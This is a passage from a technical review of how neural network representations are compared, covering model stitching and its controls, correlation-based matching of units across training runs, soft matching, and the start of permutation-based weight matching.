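Here A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A, equal to (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ when A's columns are linearly independent. The calculation is an ordinary linear regression of each receiver unit on all the sender's units, so it needs no training loop. The term c restores the averages that centring removed.

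The task loss depends only on the final answers, so it can be low even when the mapped activations are nothing like the receiver's own. Least squares penalises every difference from the receiver's activations, including those that don't affect the answer.

### Early results

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015, in *Understanding Image Representations by Measuring Their Equivariance and Equivalence*. They used 1×1 convolutions to join parts of different convolutional networks, and in many cases the joined networks came close to the accuracy of the originals. Some early layers of a network trained on Places, a dataset of scene photographs, were compatible with AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier. This suggested that early layers are fairly generic.

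In 2021 Bansal and colleagues applied the method to residual networks (ResNets), image classifiers built from blocks that each add their output to their input. They used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and fitted the map to the task loss. For networks that differed only in their seed, the penalty was at most about 3 percentage points, even though CKA between such networks could be very low. When they joined a network trained on labels to one trained mostly without them, the penalty was at most about 5 points. As a check, they used an untrained network as the sender, and the penalty was high, especially at later layers. They took the results as evidence that successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations.

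Csiszárik and colleagues independently compared both ways of fitting the map on three architectures. Two were CIFAR-10 classifiers, a plain ten-layer convolutional network with an average accuracy of 86.55 per cent and ResNet-20 with 91.95 per cent. Task-loss matching brought ResNet-20 close to the receiver's accuracy at most cuts. Its lowest relative accuracy was 80 per cent, after the first convolution. Direct matching did fairly well at almost every layer of the plain network and in the first five of ResNet-20's nine blocks, but accuracy collapsed at several other layers.

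The third architecture was Inception V1, trained to recognise 40 attributes in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Stitching between two seeds gave a relative accuracy of at least 99.8 per cent with task-loss matching and 98.7 per cent with direct matching. With a sender trained on ImageNet, task-loss matching gave between 97.0 and 99.8 per cent. These percentages overstate the method's success, because always guessing the more common answer for each attribute would score 87.6 per cent on the same scale. The worst ImageNet stitch therefore kept about three quarters of the receiver's advantage over guessing this way.

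Two of their other experiments help interpret a good score. In one, they limited the map to a rank of 4, 8 or 16, so it could pass on only that many directions. Task-loss matching then clearly outperformed least squares, which keeps the directions with the most variance. The receiver evidently relies on some lower-variance directions, which hardly affect CKA. In the other experiment, they stitched a network to itself, starting from the identity map, and trained the map to lower the CKA between its output and the original activations while keeping the task loss low. CKA fell below 0.7, but accuracy barely changed, so a receiver can perform well on activations whose geometry is rather different from that of its own.

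### Stitching distant layers

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, tested whether a layer stitches well to its counterpart and badly to distant layers, as it should if a good stitch meant that two layers do the same job. They trained 16 small ResNets of 10 to 18 layers on CIFAR-10, all to over 90 per cent accuracy, and stitched every block of each network into every block of every other, resizing the activations where necessary.

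Accuracy was high whenever the sender's layer was at the same relative depth as the receiver's or later, even when the two were far apart. A layer near the end of one network could feed a layer near the start of another with accuracy near 90 per cent. Stitching an earlier layer to a much later one gave low accuracy. Untrained networks also gave low accuracy, except at a few cuts where the map had little to undo.

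Hernandez and colleagues suggested two explanations. Late layers might keep much more detail about the image than people assume, or the map might give the receiver unrealistic activations that happen to produce the right answer. To test the second explanation, they measured how far the mapped activations were from the receiver's own. The distances were usually larger than those from maps trained to minimise them, but the difference was too small and inconsistent to show whether this explanation was right.

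Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found stronger evidence for unrealistic activations. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers (ViTs) on CIFAR-10, each from a different seed. They repeated Kornblith and colleagues' check of whether a measure finds the corresponding layer in another run. They also tested how often each measure rates a layer as most similar to itself within one network, which any reasonable measure should do every time.

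| Measure | Same layer, same network: ResNet-18 / ViT (per cent) | Corresponding layer, other run: ResNet-18 / ViT (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching, accuracy | 63.8 / 24.2 | 35.3 / 10.0 |
| Direct matching, accuracy | 100 / 100 | 66.4 / 11.9 |
| Direct matching, remaining distance | 100 / 100 | 92.5 / 25.2 |
| Linear CKA | 100 / 100 | 96.1 / 34.8 |
| Procrustes distance | 100 / 100 | 19.2 / 18.3 |
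| PWCCA | 100 / 100 | 12.5 / 8.3 |

Picking at random would be right 12.5 per cent of the time among the 8 ResNet blocks and 8.3 per cent among the 12 ViT blocks. Task-loss matching did little better than chance between ViTs. Within a single ViT, it ranked some other layer above the layer itself about three times out of four, even though the fit started from direct matching, which always ranks the layer itself first. This is probably partly because nearly all the stitches worked well, so small differences in accuracy decided the ranking. A score that is high for almost every pair of layers can't show that two particular layers correspond.

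Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector network for each layer to distinguish the receiver's normal activations from out-of-distribution ones. They then used these detectors to compare the mapped activations with the receiver's own. A separation score of 0.5 means the detector can't distinguish the two, and 1 means it separates them completely. For task-loss matching, most scores were close to 1. The main exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves or to their counterparts. Some maps that joined a layer to itself produced activations far from normal, even though they had started as the identity.

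Direct matching, by contrast, gave high accuracy only when the detector classed the mapped activations as normal. It also did well on Ding and colleagues' tests of whether an index tracks differences in what a layer can do. Across both tests, two architectures and three datasets, its lowest average rank correlation was 0.67, compared with 0.49 for CKA, 0.30 for PWCCA and about zero for Procrustes, the index that Ding and colleagues had favoured.

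All these networks classify images, and Balogh and Jelasity leave open how much the problem depends on the task or model size. The results are consistent with the early finding that corresponding layers can be stitched, but they show that distant layers often can be too, so the finding is much weaker evidence of correspondence than it first seemed.

### Senders with unrelated information

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) found in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that two networks trained on the same images can be compatible even if they use different information. They added coloured backgrounds to MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. One ResNet-18 learned to recognise digits on backgrounds of random colour, so it had to use shape. Another learned to recognise the colour and ignore the digit. They stitched the colour network into the digit network, and trained and tested the stitching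 layer on images where each digit always had the same background colour. The stitched network was more accurate than the original digit network at every cut.

The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits altogether. They trained a sender on plain patches of colour, each standing for one digit, and stitched it into a receiver trained on grey digits. They used only colour patches to fit and test the map. The receiver's accuracy on its own task was 99.0 per cent, and the stitched network reached 100 per cent at every cut.

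They then replaced the sender with random numbers. For each class they drew a random point in activation space and added noise to it to make thousands of examples. These clusters also stitched into the digit network at full accuracy. Larger networks and different kinds of data gave similar results, though only at later layers:

| Source of activations | Receiver | Receiver's accuracy on its own task (per cent) | Stitched accuracy (per cent) |
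|---|---|---|---|
| Random clusters, one per class | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 76.1 | Below 5 before the first two blocks, 96.6 before the third, 100 at later cuts |
| ImageNet network shown photographs from ten classes | ResNet-50 trained on recordings of ten kinds of birdsong | 78.0 | 15.4 before the first block, 88.4 before the last layer |

A stitch can work well even when it joins activations that stand for different things. Perhaps the clearest example is from Smith and colleagues, who stitched a digit classifier to itself but shifted the labels by one, so the stitching layer had to turn the sender's activations for a 7 into activations the receiver would classify as an 8. This worked at later layers, even though the network must represent a 7 and an 8 differently to tell them apart.

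Smith and colleagues attribute these results to clustering. Suppose a fully connected layer has ten tight clusters of activations, one per class, whose centres are affinely independent, as random points in a space of hundreds of dimensions almost always are. An affine map can then send the centres to any ten points, including the receiver's average activations for the ten classes, regardless of what originally separated the clusters. A 1×1 convolution has less freedom because it uses the same map at every position, but in the experiments it often had enough. When Smith and colleagues doubled the radius of the noise clusters at one cut of a digit network, accuracy fell from 99.7 to 96.0 per cent, as expected if stitching depends on how well the clusters are separated. Clustering would also explain the results for distant layers, since late layers of a classifier already separate the classes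 well.

The map can also raise accuracy above the receiver's own, so a gain is hard to interpret. Bansal and colleagues found that senders trained longer or on more data could improve a receiver, and inferred that those senders had better representations. But Smith and colleagues raised the digit network's accuracy on the colour-matched images from 97.8 to 99.5 per cent by stitching it to itself. Stitching the colour-patch network into the digit network raised accuracy from 97.8 to 99.9 per cent, and the reverse stitch raised it from 68.6 to 98.5 per cent, so by Bansal and colleagues' reasoning each network would have better representations than the other.

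Most of these tests fit the map to data the receiver was not trained on, which researchers don't normally do when comparing two seeds. Two runs on the same photographs are much more likely to use the same cues than a colour network and a digit network are. But stitched accuracy is not evidence that they do, because it would be just as high without any shared cues.

### Comparing what the two networks ignore

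Ordinary stitching checks only whether the receiver can use the differences between inputs that the sender preserves. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose also checking whether the receiver ignores the differences that the sender ignores.

For each training image x, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels for 200 steps, until the sender's activations at the cut nearly match its activations for x. The resulting image, x′, may look nothing like x to a person, and another network may respond to the two very differently. They fit the map on these synthetic images, using the receiver's own response to x′ as the target, and then test the stitched network on ordinary images.

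The map gets almost the same input for x′ as it would for x. If the receiver also responds to both images in the same way, a map fitted on x′ will work on ordinary images too. Otherwise the map learns to produce the wrong outputs. With a colour-only sender, for example, x′ would need to have the right colour but would not need to contain a recognisable digit, so a digit network's response to it would be a useless target. The method works only if the targets come from the receiver. With the true labels as targets, it gives much the same results as ordinary stitching.

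Athanasiadis and colleagues measured similarity by comparing class probabilities instead of accuracy. For each image, they calculated agreement as p·q / max(p·p, q·q), where p and q are the receiver's and the stitched network's probabilities. The agreement is 1 when p and q are identical. They stitched each of four senders into the same receiver, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The senders were the receiver itself, a network trained from another seed, a network trained mostly without labels, and a network trained on images with an added coloured pixel that revealed the class.

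Ordinary stitching gave high agreement in the deep layers for all four senders, as did direct matching. With the new method, agreement for the pixel-trained sender quickly fell to the level of chance. Agreement declined faster for each successive sender, so even a change of seed lowered it. The method also mostly stopped the map from exploiting coloured pixels that were absent from both networks' training data. It showed less similarity than ordinary stitching between standard networks and networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause errors. Agreement was highest between pairs of resistant networks. The main findings held for VGG-16 and two sizes of ViT, and on a larger set of images.

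No independent measure of similarity exists to check these scores against, so Athanasiadis and colleagues judged the method by whether it ranked the senders as expected. They tested only image classifiers. No way of fitting the map was best for every architecture, and fitting it to the receiver's output probabilities failed to recover the identity when they stitched a large ViT to itself. The method also needs a new synthetic training set for each sender and each cut. A low score may partly reflect odd responses to synthetic images. Earlier work found that networks without adversarial training are each insensitive to things that other networks respond to, so two such runs could agree on real photographs and still differ on images made from noise.

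### Failed stitches and controls

A failed stitch may only mean that the fitting procedure missed a good map. Csiszárik and colleagues trained 50 maps from random starting values and 50 from the least-squares solution for the same pair of networks. Some of the randomly started maps got stuck at poor solutions, while those started from least squares did consistently well. They describe any stitched network's performance as a lower bound on what is possible. In one test with noise clusters and a VGG19 receiver, Smith and colleagues got accuracies between 40 and 80 per cent by changing only the map's starting values.

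Direct matching avoids this problem because it has an exact solution, but it can still fail because least squares treats all errors alike, including those that push an input across one of the receiver's decision boundaries. Csiszárik and colleagues got clearly better accuracy from direct matching on their plain network when they gave more weight to large activations. Hernandez and colleagues trained maps by gradient descent to reproduce the receiver's activations, and the stitched networks had low accuracy even after 30 epochs. Low accuracy after direct matching is therefore weak evidence that two layers differ.

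Balogh and Jelasity argue that task-loss matching is still suitable for showing a lack of similarity, because it succeeds so easily that failure should mean something. That seems reasonable if several starting points, including the least-squares one, all fail and the same procedure works on an easier case. Four controls help with interpreting both successes and failures:

| Control | What to do | How to interpret the result |
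|---|---|---|
| Noise sender | Replace the sender's activations with random clusters of the same shape, one cluster per class | If accuracy is high, any layer that separates the classes could pass at this cut |
| Untrained sender | Use the same architecture with random weights, and the same data and fitting procedure | Only accuracy above this level could be due to the sender's training |
| Self-stitching | Use the receiver as its own sender, and start the map from random values | Accuracy below the receiver's shows a poor fit, since the identity would be perfect. Accuracy above it shows that the map adds something of its own |
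| Direct matching | Fit the map by least squares and test it without further training | High accuracy is better evidence than under the task loss, because the fit aims at the receiver's own activations |

The untrained sender has to be tested separately for each dataset and cut. Stitching from an untrained sender failed at later layers in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, but Smith and colleagues stitched an untrained ResNet-18, fed with colour patches, into a digit network and got 100 per cent accuracy at every cut. Random weights keep such simple inputs well separated. It also helps to stitch the sender into several layers of the receiver, since a high score at the corresponding layer is little evidence that the layers correspond if distant layers score just as well.

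### Why the map doesn't pair units

Even a stitch that passes every control can't show that single units correspond. The value it supplies to the receiver's unit j is

m₁ⱼa₁ + m₂ⱼa₂ + … + mₚⱼaₚ + cⱼ,

a weighted sum of all p sender units. Suppose someone scrambles the sender's activations with an invertible matrix Q, so that A becomes AQ. Changing the map from M to Q⁻¹M cancels the scrambling exactly, because AQQ⁻¹M = AM. The best possible stitch is therefore equally good whether the sender's units match the receiver's one to one or are arbitrary mixtures of them.

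The pair of two-unit layers from the discussion of CKA, where one is the other rotated by 45 degrees, shows this in miniature. Direct matching finds the map

M = (0.71, 0.71; −0.71, 0.71),

with the semicolon separating its two rows. The receiver gets exactly its usual activations, so relative accuracy is 100 per cent. Yet each receiver unit draws equally on both sender units, and neither has a counterpart.

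A large entry in M may not indicate that two units correspond, because the entries depend on the scale of each unit. Also, when sender units are correlated, several quite different maps can work equally well. If the sender has two identical copies of a unit, for example, any division of the weight between them gives the same output. Csiszárik and colleagues also found meaningful differences between good maps. They trained several maps for the same cut from different starting values, kept those with at least 80 per cent relative accuracy, and tested weighted averages of pairs of them. The averages worked at most layers, but not always at the first three.

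Penalising the size of a map's entries pushes many of them to zero, which makes the map easier to read. In Csiszárik and colleagues' plain network, accuracy under direct matching dropped drastically once about 80 to 90 per cent of the entries were zero, but task-loss matching still found useful maps at that point. Even with 90 per cent zeros, a map between two layers of 64 units uses about six sender units for each receiver unit on average. Csiszárik and colleagues concluded that the relationship between two layers is typically not a simple pairing of units.

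A sparse map also doesn't guarantee that the two networks use the same information. Smith and colleagues added a similar penalty when stitching a colour network into a digit network, and accuracy stayed above 99 per cent at every cut. Stronger penalties lowered accuracy at some cuts, but they also lowered it when the colour network was stitched to itself.

Stitching therefore provides evidence for the claims in the lower rows of the table. High accuracy under the task loss supports the claim that the sender's activations are useful to later layers, but only in the weak sense that some affine map of them makes the receiver give the right answers. High accuracy under direct matching, if well above the controls, suggests that the sender's linear span includes most of what the receiver's later layers use. Testing a claim about single units would require a map that can only reorder them, or a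 score for each pair of units, such as the correlation between their activations on the same inputs.

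## Pairing units by their activations

Activation matching gives a score to every possible pair of units, one from each run, according to how similarly they respond to the same inputs. Record the same hidden layer of both networks on n shared inputs, in the centred tables A and B, and divide each column by its length. Then

R = AᵀB

is a table of correlations. Its entry rᵢⱼ is 1 if unit i of the first run and unit j of the second rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relation. For a convolutional layer, the rows are again positions in images.

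Correlation ignores the scale of activations, which can differ widely between corresponding units. In the second layer of Li and colleagues' ImageNet networks, a unit that responds to horizontal lines had an average activation of 121.8 in one run, while similar units in two other runs averaged 27.2 and 26.9. Correlation can miss nonlinear relations, so Li and colleagues also tried mutual information, which measures how much knowing one unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the other's. This made little difference, and seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same. A tanh unit can reappear in another run with its sign flipped, so the absolute value of the correlation is the natural score for tanh units.

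### Two ways to choose partners

Semi-matching gives each unit of the first run the unit of the second run that correlates with it most, even if another unit has the same partner. One-to-one matching uses each unit once and solves the assignment problem, so it picks the pairing with the highest total correlation. Suppose each layer has three units, with these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
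| A1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Semi-matching takes the largest correlation in each row, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which average 0.80. A1 and A2 are both matched to B1, and B2 is left unmatched. Of the six possible one-to-one pairings, the best matches A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3. Its correlations are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.7, which average 0.63, and A2 is now paired with a unit it correlates with only weakly. Matching A2 with B1 and A1 with B2 instead would give a lower total, because A1 and B2 have a correlation of only 0.2.

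This is another example of the problem with split units. A1 and A2 might both respond to faces, while the second run has only one face unit, B1. Its other unit, B2, responds to something that no unit in the first run tracks closely. The 0.3 correlation is not evidence that the second run lacks A2's feature, because A2 correlates with B1 at 0.8. If a unit has a good partner under semi-matching but a poor one under one-to-one matching, the two runs probably differ in how many units represent a feature. If both partners are poor, no single unit in the other run does anything similar.

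Semi-matching also depends on which run comes first. Starting from the second run means taking the largest number in each column (0.9, 0.4 and 0.7), which gives an average of 0.67. Computing both directions is worthwhile because only the second shows that B2 has no good counterpart.

One-to-one matching has a different drawback. It maximises the total correlation across all pairs, so a unit may be assigned its second-best match or worse, even if a nearly perfect partner exists. If two units have correlations (0.9, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.1) with two others, pairing off the strongest match first gives 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, but the optimal assignment breaks up that pair and gets 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. A stricter rule avoids this by keeping only mutual best matches, pairs in which each unit is the other's best partner. In the three-unit example, it keeps A1 with B1 and A3 with B3, and leaves A2 unmatched.

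### The correlation that chance produces

Even a unit with no counterpart has a best partner, and in a wide layer that partner can look convincing. On n independent inputs, the correlation between two unrelated units varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The largest of d independent draws from a normal distribution lies roughly √(2 ln d) standard deviations above the average. The best of d unrelated units therefore reaches a correlation of roughly

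√(2 ln d / n).

| Units to choose from | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 4,096 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

The formula slightly overestimates the average best correlation expected by chance, which is closer to 0.35 for 4,096 units and 100 inputs. An average of 0.35 on 100 images could therefore be pure chance. The formula still shows that the number of inputs matters much more than the number of units. One-to-one matching is almost as vulnerable to chance correlations, because a large table of them contains enough high values to give most units a high one.

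Chance correlations in real layers can be higher than the formula suggests, for two reasons. First, neighbouring positions in an image look alike, so 1,000 images with 169 positions each provide far fewer than 169,000 independent inputs. It is safer to count only the images. Second, the formula assumes that each correlation draws on many inputs, which is false for units that are rarely active. In an extreme case, every unit is active on just one of 1,000 inputs, chosen at random. Two units active on the same input then have a correlation of exactly 1, and a unit with 4,096 candidates has a 98 per cent chance of having at least one such match.

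The simplest remedy is to choose the pairs on one half of the images and measure their correlations on the other half. Pairs that matched by chance should not correlate on new images, so two unrelated layers score about zero on average. The split should be by image, because otherwise positions from the same image end up in both halves. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (Shah and Khosla, 2025) uses a similar precaution and scores its matches on a held-out 20 per cent of the inputs.

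Splitting the images can make the measured correlations too low, since a small first half may pick the wrong partner for a unit that has a good one. The split also removes the selection bias only for the pairs as a group. If someone reports the highest of 4,096 second-half correlations, that number is again biased upward by selection, and confirming it takes a third set of images.

### Four networks trained on ImageNet

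Li and colleagues used both kinds of matching on their four ImageNet networks, which were based on AlexNet and had five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. They computed the correlations over all positions in ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Each convolutional layer has at most 384 channels, so the chance level given by the formula is below 0.02, even if each image counts as only one sample. Chance therefore explains almost none of what they found.

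For one pair of networks, they counted the units in the first that had no partner in the second with a correlation above 0.5, even under semi-matching. They also tried to predict each unit of one network from a weighted sum of the other's units, and measured the squared error:

| Convolutional layer | Channels | No partner above 0.5 (per cent) | Prediction error, all units available | Prediction error, few units available |
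|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17 | 0.170 | 0.172 |
| 2 | 256 | 37 | 0.372 | 0.392 |
| 3 | 384 | 63 | 0.434 | 0.462 |
| 4 | 384 | 92 | 0.478 | 0.477 |
| 5 | 256 | 75 | 0.484 | 0.436 |

In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1, and the worst about 0.3. Semi-matching and one-to-one matching chose the same partner for most units, particularly the well-matched ones. Where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner often had a much lower correlation, as with A2 in the example. Under both methods, the average correlation was highest in the first layer and lowest in the fourth.

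*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* points out that a unit that responds to one feature has a correlation of only 1/√k with a unit that mixes k unrelated features in equal parts. That is 0.58 for three features and 0.5 for four. A threshold of 0.5 can therefore miss a feature that is spread over several mixed units in the other run, so the 92 per cent in the fourth layer doesn't mean that the second network lacked 92 per cent of the first network's features.

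The predictions in the last two columns test for this kind of spreading. Li and colleagues fitted them with a lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the size of its weights, like the one that makes stitching maps sparse. The "few units" column uses a penalty of 10⁻³, which set most weights to zero in the first two layers but barely raised the error. In the second layer, the map used an average of 2.5 units of one network to predict each unit of the other. For the first layer, Li and colleagues preferred a slightly stronger penalty, which left an average of 4.7 units per prediction and raised the error to 0.235. Many units without a single good counterpart therefore had a small group of counterparts. This supports the "same small group of units" row of the table of claims, at least for these two layers.

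The last three layers are harder to interpret. Their errors were 0.43 to 0.48, close to the error of about 0.5 that every layer had under the strongest penalty, which should leave almost nothing of the map. The maps therefore predicted little, but this may be because they were fitted poorly. In the fourth layer, a mild penalty of 10⁻⁴ lowered the error from 0.478 to 0.423, although an unpenalised map can always fit its training data at least as well as a penalised one. The unpenalised map had probably either not finished training or fitted noise. Li and colleagues say they don't fully understand the poor results and draw no strong conclusions from these layers.

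They also grouped units from both networks by clustering the table of correlations. Some groups contained more units from one network than from the other, which is direct evidence that some units lack a good one-to-one partner because the networks use different numbers of units for similar features. In the second layer, for example, units 89, 90, 134 and 226 of one network and units 2, 39 and 83 of the other all responded to green objects. A one-to-one pairing has to match one of the first network's four units with a unit outside the group.

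### Groups of units that span the same space

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, replaced this clustering with an exact definition of when two groups of units match. A group X from one run matches a group Y from the other if a weighted sum of Y's units can reproduce each unit in X to within a tolerance ε, and vice versa. The distance between a unit's reproduced and real activations can be at most ε times the length of that unit's real activation vector.

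The union of two matches is also a match, so every pair of layers has a single largest match that contains all the others. A simple procedure finds it by starting with all the units of both layers. It deletes each unit of the first layer that the second can't reproduce, then each unit of the second that the remaining units of the first can't reproduce, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The proportion of units that remain is the layers' maximum matching similarity.

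A large match gives little information about single units, so Wang and colleagues also looked for simple matches, which can't be formed by combining smaller ones. Suppose the layer has two units in each run. The first units are identical, and the second run's other unit is the sum of the first run's two units. The identical units form a simple match. All four units form another, because the two remaining units don't match each other. If two runs shared most of their units one to one, the layer would contain many simple matches of one unit each.

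Wang and colleagues trained five networks from different seeds for each of several architectures, including VGG16 and ResNet-18, mostly on CIFAR-10. They found very little similarity in most convolutional layers, and almost none in deeper networks. Similarity was higher near the input and often near the output, which they attributed to the shared images and labels. Even in those layers, very few simple matches involved small sets of units. They concluded that almost no unit, or small set of units, had a counterpart in another run.

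The two tests set different standards for a match, so this result is not directly comparable with the one for the first layers of Li and colleagues' networks, although it looks much worse. Once the activations are centred, two units with a correlation of 0.9 are √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.44 apart relative to their length, so they don't match each other at any ε below 0.44. Units with a correlation of 0.5 match only if ε is at least 0.87.

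Requiring groups to reproduce each other in both directions also excludes much partial sharing. Suppose one run has separate units for fur and whiskers, with uncorrelated activations of equal strength. The other has one unit for the sum of the two and one for something unrelated. The first run's units reproduce the sum perfectly, but the sum unit can't reproduce fur or whiskers unless ε is at least 0.71. With a smaller ε, the procedure deletes the fur and whiskers units, the sum unit has nothing left to match, and the similarity is zero. Mean CCA would be 0.5 because the layers share one of their two dimensions.

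Wang and colleagues themselves ask whether the networks really learn different things or subspace matching is a poor measure. High CKA scores don't answer this, because they depend mostly on a few high-variance directions, whereas subspace matching counts every unit equally. The low subspace matching scores are good evidence that these runs were not reordered copies of each other, but weaker evidence that they had little in common.

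### Layers of different widths

One-to-one matching needs layers of equal width, which two runs of one architecture always have but different architectures usually don't. Semi-matching still works when widths differ, but it favours wide layers, because a unit with more candidates tends to have a better match, either by chance or because the wide layer contains a greater variety of units.

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, give an example with three layers. X and Y have three units each, and no unit of X is similar to any unit of Y. Z has six units, copies of those in X and Y. Semi-matching gives a perfect score of 1 from X to Z and from Y to Z, but a score of 0 from X to Y. A researcher who compared many networks with Z might conclude that they all shared the same units. Pairing each unit of the narrower layer with a different unit of the wider one, and ignoring the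 rest, gives the same scores.

Their alternative, soft matching, lets units split their match among several partners but makes every unit count. For layers with p and q units, it finds the weights Pᵢⱼ that

maximise Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼrᵢⱼ,

where no weight is negative, the weights for each unit of the first layer add up to 1/p, and those for each unit of the second add up to 1/q. Khosla and Williams compare this to shipping goods between warehouses. Each of the p senders holds an equal share of the goods, each of the q receivers needs an equal share, and the plan should send goods between similar units as far as possible.

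In the example, each unit of X has a weight of 1/3 to distribute, and each unit of Z can receive only 1/6. A unit of X can therefore send only half its weight to its copy in Z, and the other half has to go to an unrelated unit. The soft-matching score between X and Z is 0.5 in both directions, because half of Z's units have no counterpart in X.

When the widths are equal, soft matching gives the same answer as one-to-one matching. Splitting is allowed but never improves the total, because the total is a linear function of the weights and so reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of permitted plans. A theorem by Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann shows that these corners are exactly the one-to-one pairings. A computer can therefore find the best pairing of 512 units with general linear programming methods, or faster specialised ones, without trying all 512! pairings.

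Soft matching handles split units correctly only when every unit is split into the same number of copies. If the second layer contains two copies of every unit in the first, the score is 1. But suppose the first layer has a face unit and a dog unit, and the second has two face units and one dog unit. The dog unit in the first layer has a weight of 1/2, while the one in the second has a weight of only 1/3. The remaining 1/6 has to be matched to a face unit, so the score is 5/6 if faces and dogs are unrelated, even though both layers represent the same things. The same problem arises when two runs of the same width split their features differently, because soft matching reduces to one-to-one matching when the widths are equal.

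Khosla and Williams used the method to compare ResNet-20 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, along with other pairs that differed in architecture or training data. They found that units in both early and late layers matched better than they would after a random rotation of one layer's axes. Shah and Khosla extended soft matching to whole networks. They computed a soft-matching cost for every pair of layers, then solved a second soft-matching problem to decide how much of each layer to match with each layer of the other network. A layer can have several partners, which helps when the networks differ in depth. Their final score measures how well a weighted combination of matched units predicts each unit on held-out inputs, so a high score doesn't imply that any single unit is a good match.

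### Matches across recent vision models

Recent work has applied unit matching to much larger vision models, usually across architectures instead of seeds. Two architectures have less in common than two runs of the same one, so a match between them is stronger evidence that a unit is common. If a unit has no match, the difference in architecture may be the reason, so this is weaker evidence that two runs of one architecture would differ.

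Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, examined which units have counterparts across four vision models (a VGG-19, a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers). They scored each unit by its highest absolute correlation with any unit in another model, and by an automatic measure of interpretability, which is high for units that respond selectively to one kind of image. More interpretable units tended to have better counterparts in all twelve comparisons (each pair of models in both directions). The bias of semi-matching towards wide layers can't explain this, because every unit in a given comparison is matched against the same candidates.

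The finding fits a theorem in the same paper. Zhou and Klindt proved that, in an idealised classification task, if networks have as many units as there are underlying variables and activations can't be negative, the most economical optimal network has exactly one unit per variable. The units of two such networks would match one to one, apart from order and scale. The theorem assumes, among other things, that training finds the best possible solution, and Zhou and Klindt caution that real networks are far from this ideal.

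Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, counted mutual best matches in models of increasing size. They paired image generators with image-recognition models, from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters, and correlated their units on 50,000 generated images. The number of matches grew as the number of units raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has about four times as many matches, so the proportion of units with a match falls by about 60 per cent. They found the same pattern in language models. Other researchers had already matched units across small GPT-2 models trained from different seeds.

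Two units can be each other's best match by chance, because the mutual requirement sets no minimum correlation. In a d × d table of unrelated random numbers, a given entry is the largest of the 2d − 1 entries in its row and column with probability 1/(2d − 1), so about d/2 units would have a mutual best match by chance. Dravid and colleagues measured the chance level by shuffling one model's activations across images and positions, which left only about 20 to 100 matches in models with tens of thousands of units or more. That is far below d/2, probably because real activations are not independent and a few units become the best partner of many others. Shuffling single positions also breaks up the images, so the true chance level may be somewhat higher. Untrained networks also gave few matches, and the number didn't rise steadily with model size in either control.

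As the models grew, the matched units also became more selective. Dravid and colleagues showed a language model the 20 images that activated each unit most and asked whether they shared a single visual feature. With increasing model size, the proportion of units that passed this test rose among matched units and fell among the rest. The researchers suggest that features compete for a limited number of units, so only the most useful features have largely dedicated units, while the rest share units in ways that differ between networks.

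That would explain why some units have near-perfect counterparts in another run while many have none. Because units differ this much, an average over the whole layer is a poor summary. The full list of held-out correlations is more informative because each correlation is evidence about a particular unit. The stronger claim that the second run is a reordered and rescaled copy of the first requires nearly every unit to have a one-to-one partner with a correlation close to 1.

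Even a perfect correlation describes only how the units respond to the tested inputs. Two units might be active on exactly the same pictures of dogs, but one could raise the score for "dog" while the other lowers the score for "cat". Their outgoing weights would differ, but activation matching doesn't use those weights.

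## Pairing units by their weights

Weight matching compares the incoming and outgoing weights of units in two trained networks, and it requires no data. If two units in the first hidden layer have the same incoming weights and bias, they have the same activation on every possible input. If their outgoing weights also match, the next layer uses them in the same way.

The best-known version comes from *Git Re-Basin*, in which Ainsworth and colleagues reorder the units of one network so that its weights lie as close as possible to the other's. Write Wₖᴬ and Wₖᴮ for the two networks' weights into layer k, and Pₖ for the permutation that reorders layer k of the second network. Biases can go in as an extra column of weights. For a network with two hidden layers, the squared distance is

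‖W₁ᴬ − P₁W₁ᴮ‖² + ‖W₂ᴬ − P₂W₂ᴮP₁ᵀ‖² + ‖W₃ᴬ − W₃ᴮP₂ᵀ‖².

Reordering changes the position of weights but not their size, so making this distance as small as possible is the same as maximising

⟨W₁ᴬ, P₁W₁ᴮ⟩ + ⟨W₂ᴬ, P₂W₂ᴮP₁ᵀ⟩ + ⟨W₃ᴬ, W₃ᴮP₂ᵀ⟩,

where the angle brackets mean multiplying the entries of two matrices position by position and adding up the products. Each further hidden layer adds another term like the middle one. The inputs and outputs have no permutation because their order is fixed.

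### Why the layers depend on one another

The middle term contains both P₁ and P₂. A second-layer unit's incoming weights are a list of its connections to first-layer units, so comparing two such lists only makes sense once the first-layer units are paired. The first layer's pairing also depends on the second layer's, because the outgoing weights of first-layer units connect to second-layer units.

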